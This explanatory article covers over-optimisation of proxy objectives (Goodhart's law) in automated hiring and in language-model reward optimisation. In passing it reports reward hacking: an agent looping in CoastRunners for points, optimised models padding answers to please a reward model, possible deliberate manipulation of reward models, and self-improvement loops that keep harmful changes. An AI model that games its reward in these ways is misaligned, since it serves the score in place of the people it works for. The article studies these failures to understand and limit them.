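# Over-optimisation of a machine-learned objective, and how it reinforces bias in automated hiring

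## Objectives, stand-in measures and how a hiring model works

Over-optimisation is a failure of systems that optimise a measurable score in place of what their designers want. At first, raising the score also improves the intended outcome, but past some point the score keeps rising while the outcome stalls or gets worse. Economists described a version of this in monetary policy in the 1970s. Researchers now study it in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, because machine-learning methods optimise scores very strongly. Automated hiring is one place where the problem affects ordinary people. Some employers screen applicants with models that learned from earlier hiring. Such a model ranks people by how closely they match a recorded stand-in for a good employee.

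### What a system optimises

An objective function is a formula that gives a number to every possible answer to a problem. The computer searches for the answer with the highest number, or the lowest if the number counts errors. The direction makes no difference: as Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out, minimising a loss L is the same task as maximising exp(−L). They write the general learning problem in roughly this form:

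minimise over θ: E(θ) + λ·Ω(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. E measures how badly the model does on the available data, for instance how far off its predictions are. Ω is a penalty that favours simpler or more robust models, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If a quality the designers care about appears in neither the formula nor the data, training does nothing to preserve it.

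The true goal, G, is what the designers want, and the proxy, M, is the quantity that the computer optimises. The discrepancy, ξ, is the gap between them, so M = G + ξ. When ξ is large and positive, the proxy overrates an answer.

G is hard to optimise directly because a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, and Maier and colleagues argue that human wishes rarely come in that form. Wishes are vague, depend on context, and do not settle unusual cases. Even one person seldom has preferences consistent enough for a single formula to capture. In hiring, G is also hard to measure. An employer wants somebody who will do good work, but that work happens months or years after the decision, managers disagree about its quality, and nobody observes it for rejected applicants. On the day of the decision, the employer has a CV, perhaps a test result, and a record of whom it hired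 before.

A proxy that correlates with the goal is still better than no information. The difference between proxy and goal may hardly matter if the proxy is optimised only lightly, so its usefulness depends a lot on how strongly it is optimised.

### Two ways of optimising harder

Suppose an employer receives 2,400 applications and ranks them by score. Keeping the top half relies only lightly on the score. Keeping the top 24, or 1%, relies on it far more, because small differences between people who all scored very well then decide who makes the list. Optimisation pressure here means how small a fraction of applicants the employer keeps.

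Training changes the model's parameters slightly in whatever direction raises the score, and repeats this step many thousands of times, rather than picking from a ready-made pool. Pressure builds with each step, and researchers can gauge it by how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. For example, a language model trained against a score for helpful answers gives much the same answers as before after a little training, but after a lot it may give answers that the original model would almost never have produced.

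Maier and colleagues connect training to selection by treating the trained model as a random draw from the possible models. They represent stronger optimisation by restricting the draw to models whose proxy score falls in the top fraction α, with α shrinking towards zero. Under this assumption, results about picking the best-scoring candidates also apply to training. This is an idealisation, because real training follows one path from one starting point and never compares all possible models. A theorem about a shrinking top fraction therefore applies to real training only approximately.

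Either way, a score can be high because G is high or because the error ξ is high, and errors can affect the result more when selection is stricter.

### Goodhart's law

The problem with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he spoke about monetary targeting, the policy of steering an economy by setting a target for the growth of its money supply. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." Goodhart himself called this a "throwaway remark", according to *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, an article from the think tank Radix UK.

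Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities in the data, not flukes. A regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A policy that relies on it can change those institutions and so destroy the regularity.

Most people now quote a later wording from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern used examinations as an example. The more students are expected to get a good result, the less useful that result is for distinguishing between them.

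Both wordings describe a measure losing its value, but neither specifies whether the goal stops improving or gets worse. The term over-optimisation covers both outcomes. In Goodhart's and Strathern's cases, banks, universities and students change what they do in response to the target. A machine-learning system can have the same problem even when nobody responds to the target, because a search through a fixed set of options will turn up the ones that the proxy overrates. Both can happen in hiring, since applicants also learn to write for the software.

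### Overfitting and reward hacking

Overfitting, which is often confused with over-optimisation, occurs when a model fits its training sample well but fails on new data. A finite sample contains coincidences, and a flexible enough model will learn them. If a firm trains a model on 50 employees who happen to share some quirk, the model may reward that quirk, even though the next 50 good employees may lack it.

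Maier and colleagues class this as estimation error, which arises because developers train on a limited sample and not on the full range of cases the model will have to handle. A trained model also falls short of its objective because its design cannot represent the ideal solution and because the search stops early, but unlike a limited sample, these two faults do not change the target itself. In their example, a vision model learned to associate foliage with insects, so it may fail on an insect photographed against an unusual background.

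The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on data held back from training. This check does not catch a bad proxy, because the held-back data contain the same proxy. A model could predict almost perfectly which new applicants the firm would have hired and still be a poor guide to who would do the job well. More data of the same kind would only make it better at predicting the firm's hiring decisions.

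Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means using a loophole to satisfy an objective as literally written. The standard example is an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave rewards for hitting checkpoints along the course, and the agent learned to circle endlessly collecting these rewards, which earned it an excellent score even though it never finished the race.

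The three ideas overlap because a score on a sample is a proxy for the score on all cases. If a model trains too long on the same data, its sample score may keep improving while its performance on new data declines, which is both overfitting and over-optimisation. Maier and colleagues also count specification gaming as a manifestation of Goodhart's law. But over-optimisation can happen without a loophole, because ordinary measurement error can produce it if very large errors are common enough. The remedies differ. More data helps against overfitting, and a designer who spots a loophole can rewrite the rule. If the proxy is a mediocre measure of the goal, the designer can find a better one or optimise the current one less strongly.

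### From past records to a recommendation

A hiring model is an ordinary prediction model applied to people. One unusually well-documented example is from pymetrics, a company that built screening models for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

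To build a hiring model, an employer typically supplies past applications and the outcome of each, such as "was hired" or "was still here after a year". The model learns to predict this outcome, which is called the label. For each client, pymetrics instead used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use.

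The vendor next chooses the features, the facts about each person that the model may use. Many vendors take them from CVs or video interviews. Pymetrics had applicants to its clients play 12 or 16 short online games, which it designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The vendor then fits the model by adjusting its parameters until, as far as possible, the employees' profiles receive high scores and the random profiles low ones.

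The model could then use any new applicant's game data to produce a score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off at 0.5 converted into "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Some clients preferred finer bands, such as five tiers.

People then review the applicants, mostly those above the cutoff. A position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. This is a reasonable inference at such volumes, but their data do not include the employers' final decisions.

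Proxies enter this process at several points, and the most consequential is the label, which treats currently working at the firm as a stand-in for being good at the job. The comparison group makes this proxy even weaker, because the negative examples are random people rather than people who did the job badly. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the people a firm chose from people in general, which can include traits that earlier recruiters favoured, whether or not those traits help with the work.

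The features are further removed from the ability to do the job, because performance in a game stands in for a trait, which in turn stands in for that ability. Simpler recruiting software uses cruder substitutes. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) found that most systems use items such as a college degree as a stand-in for skills and work ethic, and that most exclude applicants outright for failing certain criteria, such as having no gap in full-time employment. The study surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of the employers, 88% agreed that the process screens out qualified high-skill candidates because they do not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed that it does so for middle-skill candidates. These figures are opinions rather than a count of good workers lost, but they come from the software's own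 customers.

The cut-off is the midpoint of the scoring scale and is not based on anything about the job. The model rates applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly identical, but probably only the second gets a human reader. The cut-off also sets the optimisation pressure. An employer who reads only the top tier of five applies much more pressure than the fairly small amount applied by a cut-off that lets through 58% of applicants, and the score contains the same errors in both cases.

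None of this establishes that the pymetrics models chose badly, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. Their data therefore don't measure the true goal.

Anyone can count how many applicants pass a screening stage. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. For example, if a group passes at 40% and the highest group passes at 50%, the first group's impact ratio is 0.8.

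### How many employers use such tools

SHRM, an American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of respondents worked in organisations that use AI in recruiting. The share that uses AI to screen applicants is probably lower, because SHRM reports elsewhere that the most common uses include writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening and matching CVs. The 27% is also only approximate, since the report gives the sample as 1,908 people in its text but 1,722 in its methodology note, and SHRM did not weight the answers to resemble employers at large.

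The share of applications that involve such a tool could well be higher than 27%, the share of employers that have one, because big employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. Of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% use AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100, and recruiting is the most common use at every size. Many of these employers seem not to know how well the tools work, as 56% of the HR professionals told SHRM that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

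Bommasani and colleagues cite Fuller and colleagues for a much larger figure, writing that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The original survey covered three countries, and it counted employers whose recruiting software filters or ranks candidates by any method. That includes fixed rules that are not learned from past data, such as rejecting everyone without a degree.

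## Why selecting the highest scores also selects the largest errors

An applicant's score is quality plus error (M = G + ξ), so a very high score can come from high quality, a large error in the applicant's favour, or a mixture of the two. If quality and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a mixture is the most likely explanation, because two fairly high values together are more common than one extreme value. Top-ranked applicants are therefore usually better than average and have errors more in their favour. This is true even when errors average zero across all applicants, because choosing by score favours people whose errors happened to be positive.

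### When errors follow a normal curve

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Independence means that knowing how good somebody is doesn't help predict the error in their score. The variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) √2, or about 1.414.

In any normal distribution, the top 1% average about 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% by score therefore average 2.665 × 1.414 ≈ 3.77 on M. Quality and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of this average, or about 1.88. An employer who could see G directly and select the true top 1% would get an average quality of 2.67.

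Half of the selected applicants' apparent advantage is luck. But random selection would give an average quality of 0, so selecting by score still achieves about 71% of the gain from a perfect measure. Stricter selection raises average quality further, from 1.24 for the top 10% by score to 2.38 for the top 0.1%.

The one-half comes from the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which uses a hiring pipeline as a running example, calls this share the reliability, λ. For the best scorer among N candidates, the score overstates quality on average by √(V(1 − λ)) × m_N, where V is the variance of the error and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal curve. With V = 1 and λ = 0.5, the overstatement is about 1.09 for the best of ten candidates and 1.77 for the best of 100. A test with a quarter of the error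 variance would have a reliability of 0.8, and its top 1% would average 2.38 on quality. The employer would get the same gain by being ten times as selective with the original test.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With ten options, it is 1.54.

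The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. The chosen option's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. No option is worth more than the truly best one, so this overestimate is at least the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value. This last quantity is the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero, so the chosen option's average overestimate is zero or more.

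The effect is strongest when candidates are equally or almost equally good, as finalists often are. Disappointment also occurs when options differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, gave new figures for three options truly worth −1, 0 and 1. The chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published.

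*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes the problem as an overly optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision, so choosing the top scorer is not necessarily a mistake. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. If all estimates are equally noisy and the prior expectation is the same for everyone, this lowers the forecasts without changing the ranking.

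Selecting the highest score is more dangerous when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so a random choice would do better on average. The remedy works here if the analyst knows how noisy each estimate is, but Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge would come from. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a wide enough search will also find the mistakes in the analyst's prior expectations.

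A pass mark can produce the same bias even when options don't compete with each other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well. In one of its calculations, a harmful change lowers performance by 1 point and the test noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change passes about 16% of the time, and when it passes it appears to improve performance by about 0.53 points on average.

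### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways that proxies fail. They call selection on error regressional Goodhart, and write that "it cannot be avoided" when the measure is inexact. The gap between score and quality is indeed unavoidable, but the example with normal distributions shows that it need not make selection harmful.

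In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. A hiring model could fail in this way on an applicant whose answers are unlike any in its training data.

Causal Goodhart happens when the person using a measure acts on it and so changes what it means. If a teacher coaches students in general test-taking skills, their scores may rise but become less closely correlated across two related tests. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure to serve their own aims. As the story is usually told, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Applicants who write their CVs to suit the screening software are another example.

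### When a few errors are very large

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 990 of them, the score equals the quality exactly. A fault adds 5 points to each of the other ten scores. Those ten candidates are drawn at random from the pool, so their expected quality is 0.5.

The ten inflated scores lie between 5 and 6 and all the others between 0 and 1, so these ten people always rank first. The employer's cut-off only determines how many accurately scored candidates join them. In a selection of 500, the other 490 are the best 49.5% of the 990 accurately scored candidates. Their quality runs from about 0.505 to 1 and averages 0.7525, so the whole group averages (10 × 0.5 + 490 × 0.7525) / 500 ≈ 0.75. The same calculation gives the other rows.

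| Candidates selected | Accurately scored | Their average quality | Average quality of everyone selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (top half) | 490 | 0.753 | 0.75 |
| 100 (top 10%) | 90 | 0.955 | 0.91 |
| 20 (top 2%) | 10 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| 10 (top 1%) | 0 | – | 0.50 |

Average quality peaks when the employer selects 100 people. The top 2% are no better on average than the top half, and the top 1% are no better than a random draw. Although the score is perfect for 99% of the candidates, the result of strict selection depends almost entirely on the other 1%.

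An error of 5 is about ten standard deviations from the average error in this pool and would practically never occur under a normal curve. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more common than under a normal curve. The errors in this example only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, because they take just two values, but selecting the highest scores fails for the same reason.

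### Why the tail matters

Whether strict selection works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose one candidate needs an error of 10 to reach some very high score, and a slightly better candidate needs an error of only 9. If errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error near 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one near 10, so the slightly better candidate is far more likely to get that score.

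If errors follow an exponential curve, their probability falls by a constant factor with each unit of size. With a scale of 1, an error of 99 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 100, and the ratio is the same for any two errors one unit apart. Under a power law, the probability falls as a fixed power of the error's size, so this ratio shrinks towards 1 as errors grow. If the probability falls as the cube, an error of 99 is only 3% more likely than an error of 100, so quality has hardly any effect on who gets an extreme score.

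Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved what happens to the average goal as selection becomes stricter, when the goal has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the average rises to the goal's maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of the whole pool. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results for goals without an upper limit. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is thinner than any exponential, the average goal grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to that of the whole pool.

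In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between G and M changes when only the top fraction α by score is selected and α shrinks. This correlation, written ρα, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely G and M rise and fall together within the selected group. In a weak Goodhart effect, ρα falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless. In a strong one, ρα becomes negative, so higher scorers in the selected group tend to be worse and further optimisation does harm. In an infinite one, the average goal falls without limit.

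They explain the negative correlation by how far candidates overshoot the cut-off. If the probability density of errors falls as the fourth power of their size, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average. With a cut-off of 10, candidates with G = 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those who pass average 15 on M. Candidates with G = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those who pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore have higher scores on average. With exponential errors, all candidates overshoot by the same amount on average, and in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain cut-off.

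The goal can also have a heavy tail. When both G and ξ follow power laws and the goal's tail is the heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that ρα approaches 1. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, an extreme score is more likely to belong to one of them than to an ordinary worker with a huge error.

The correlation between score and quality within the selected group does not reliably show when to stop narrowing the selection, though. In the inflated-score example, the correlation is about zero among the top 500, yet narrowing the selection to 100 still raises average quality from 0.75 to 0.91. Among those 100, the correlation is about −0.78. Among the top ten, it is exactly 1 because all ten have the same error, even though they are no better than a random draw.

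### A rule of thumb and its assumptions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough limit on how selective to be. They define ε as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If error and goal are independent, the correlation between proxy and goal over the whole pool is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), which rearranges to ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1). In some of their heavy-tailed cases, trouble begins when the selected fraction shrinks to about ε. This suggests selecting no fraction smaller than

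α ≈ √(ρ⁻² − 1)

A proxy with a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, would then be safe only for selecting roughly the top half. Selecting the top 14% would require a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995.

The rule assumes that the error is independent of the goal, that ε is small, and that the error's tail is thicker than a normal curve's. Under other conditions it can be very wrong. In the normal example, ρ ≈ 0.71 and ε = 1, so following the rule would mean making no selection, even though stricter selection always helps in that example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves find that, for normal errors, the correlation stays clearly positive until α falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For ρ = 0.99, that is about one candidate in 50 billion.

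Even with heavy-tailed errors, the rule can be too cautious. In one illustration, the goal also follows a power law and ε is 1/256, but the strong effect appears only when about one in four million is selected. The rule is useful as a warning that a high overall correlation can hide a failure among the highest scores, but it is a poor way to set a cut-off because its result depends on a tail that the correlation does not describe.

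### When the error depends on quality

Most of these results assume that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal curve and the score is exact for everyone except people whose quality is between −1 and 1, whose errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to this middle group, so the average quality of those selected cannot keep rising beyond 1 as the cut-off rises. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

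The result is worse if the weakest candidates have the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues proved that strict selection can then do worse than random choice, even when errors are normally distributed, for the same reason that the five bad actions in Arbital's example are usually selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite effect also requires the error to depend on the goal. They constructed a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as that level falls. Selecting higher and higher scores then makes outcomes worse without limit.

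Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal and may be correlated, with the goal varying more than the error. The average goal among those scoring above a high cut-off m is then approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. The average goal therefore keeps rising with the cut-off, while the correlation within the selected group falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. The top scorers are so close together that their scores no longer separate them well, but as a group they are still getting better.

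In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The average goal then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both how heavy the error's tail is and how the error is related to the goal.

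The two papers define "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, it means that the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, even if the goal's average value among them only falls back to the average for the whole pool. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use it only when the goal falls to its minimum, and they call a return to the pool average weak. The inflated-score example would therefore be strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

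### What an employer or developer could check

All of this theory depends on the tail of ξ, which people who use proxies rarely know. Maier and colleagues argue that they cannot know it in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula and so work out the distribution of the gap between goal and proxy. They conclude that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default and that developers should limit optimisation on principle.

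An employer who cannot define good work mathematically can still assess some of it after hiring. The employer could also check whether the distribution of scores has a heavy tail, as Kwa and colleagues did for two reward models, where the results mostly pointed to light tails. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the score M, not the error ξ.

Gui and colleagues propose a more direct audit, which ranks cases with known true outcomes by score and compares the average outcome in the top band with the average for the whole set. If the top band's average is worse, selection that strict does harm. They found this in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in code generation. The audit requires no assumption about tails or independence, and rescaling the scores doesn't change the result because only their order matters.

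It needs enough cases, since a set of 100 can provide little information about anything rarer than the top 1%. In the inflated-score example, a random sample of 100 candidates would contain none of the ten faulty scores about 35% of the time, and the proxy would then look perfect. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that an improvement will continue in pools larger than the one tested. Employers also usually see outcomes only for people they hired, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating tails from such biased samples as an open problem.

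An employer who cannot measure the tail may still be able to make large errors rarer by combining several measures. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among its components. Suppose the 1,000 candidates take two tests, each of which independently adds 5 points to ten random people's scores. Averaging the results would put about 20 people with inflated scores at the top instead of ten. Using each person's lower score would inflate the result only for someone whose scores were inflated on both tests, which happens to about one person in 10,000.

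This works only if the tests do not share their errors. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, for instance because they had similar training, reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators.

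## How optimising a learned reward first helps and then harms

A hiring model learns its score from records of whom employers chose. Developers of language models build a score in much the same way, from people's choices between the models' answers. They can optimise that score much harder than an employer can, because a computer can generate as many answers as they ask for, so they can measure when optimising a proxy stops helping and starts to do harm.

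### Fitting a score to people's choices

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. So developers show people a prompt with two answers, record which one they choose, and repeat this thousands of times. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. This model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, which is the proxy, M.

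The Bradley–Terry model is the standard link between scores and choices. If answers A and B have scores M_A and M_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(M_A − M_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

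Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, in which the reward model reduces many qualities to one number. The model can easily pick up features that often accompanied people's approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. If the better answers in the data also tended to be well formatted, the choices alone don't show which quality people preferred.

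### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Best-of-100 is like hiring the highest-scoring of 100 applicants.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model. When the scores come from a model of human choices, developers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

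KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the model's behaviour. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL = Σ new(y) × log(new(y) / old(y))

Suppose a model originally gives two answers with equal probability. If it doesn't change, its KL divergence from the original is zero. If it now gives the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If it always gives the first answer, the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A KL budget is a limit on this divergence.

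For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Generating ten times as many answers therefore adds only about 2.3.

### The rise and fall

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation in language models before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to check the results. In this experiment the true goal, G, is the gold score, which a computer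 can calculate for any answer.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL as the distance moved, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Their values depend on the optimisation method, the reward model and its data.

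With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 5.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gain in the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, the first 100 answers provide 94% of the greatest possible gain, so stopping well before the peak loses little. Going past the peak also does little harm at first. With best-of-n, erasing the whole gain would take 200 billion answers to one prompt, which nobody will generate. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original model because each step builds on the last.

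The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently after its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory required them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

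Larger reward models had smaller values of β and so allowed more optimisation before the decline. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

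However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model's behaviour increase KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the scores a lot. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before declining.

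### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to extremal Goodhart, in which a usual relationship breaks down in extreme cases. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, and extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Ordinary measurement error does not explain the decline, because with independent, normally distributed errors the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

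Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true score rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the answer with the highest score does no harm. Other errors can make the true score decline from the start. How the true score changes depends on which answers the proxy overrates and whether optimisation makes those answers more common.

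Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a small reward model and the larger gold model, so their results miss any gap between what people choose and what they want. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward such answers. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

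### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If C is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log C, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so more optimisation helps only until K reaches log C. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and only more data can raise the limit.

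In the proof, each possible answer has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Two separate arguments then bound the gain.

A model that starts without any information about the scores and moves by a KL divergence of K can raise its average true score by at most σ√(2K). The square root in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from this limit.

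The second limit comes from the data. C comparisons cover at most 2C different answers and give no information about the rest. Only about 2pC of those answers are relevant to a particular prompt, so even a perfect learner could do no better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), so the limit is about σ√(2 log(2pC)).

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the limit. It takes about √(2C) answers and compares every pair, which uses all C comparisons and ranks the answers. It then draws a random subset of the relevant answers, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and chooses the highest-ranked one. For large budgets and datasets, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. A version of the result also holds when people's choices are noisy.

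To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each to find the value of n that gave the highest gold score. The gain at that n closely followed √log C. For the smallest proxy with noise-free choices, the fitted √log C curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this gain (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √C and 57.1% for one proportional to C.

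A curve in log C, without the square root, fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies when the choices were noise-free, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. When random noise changed about a third of the choices, R² for the two smaller proxies dropped to around 0.95 or 0.96, and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest one. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the formula is right, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

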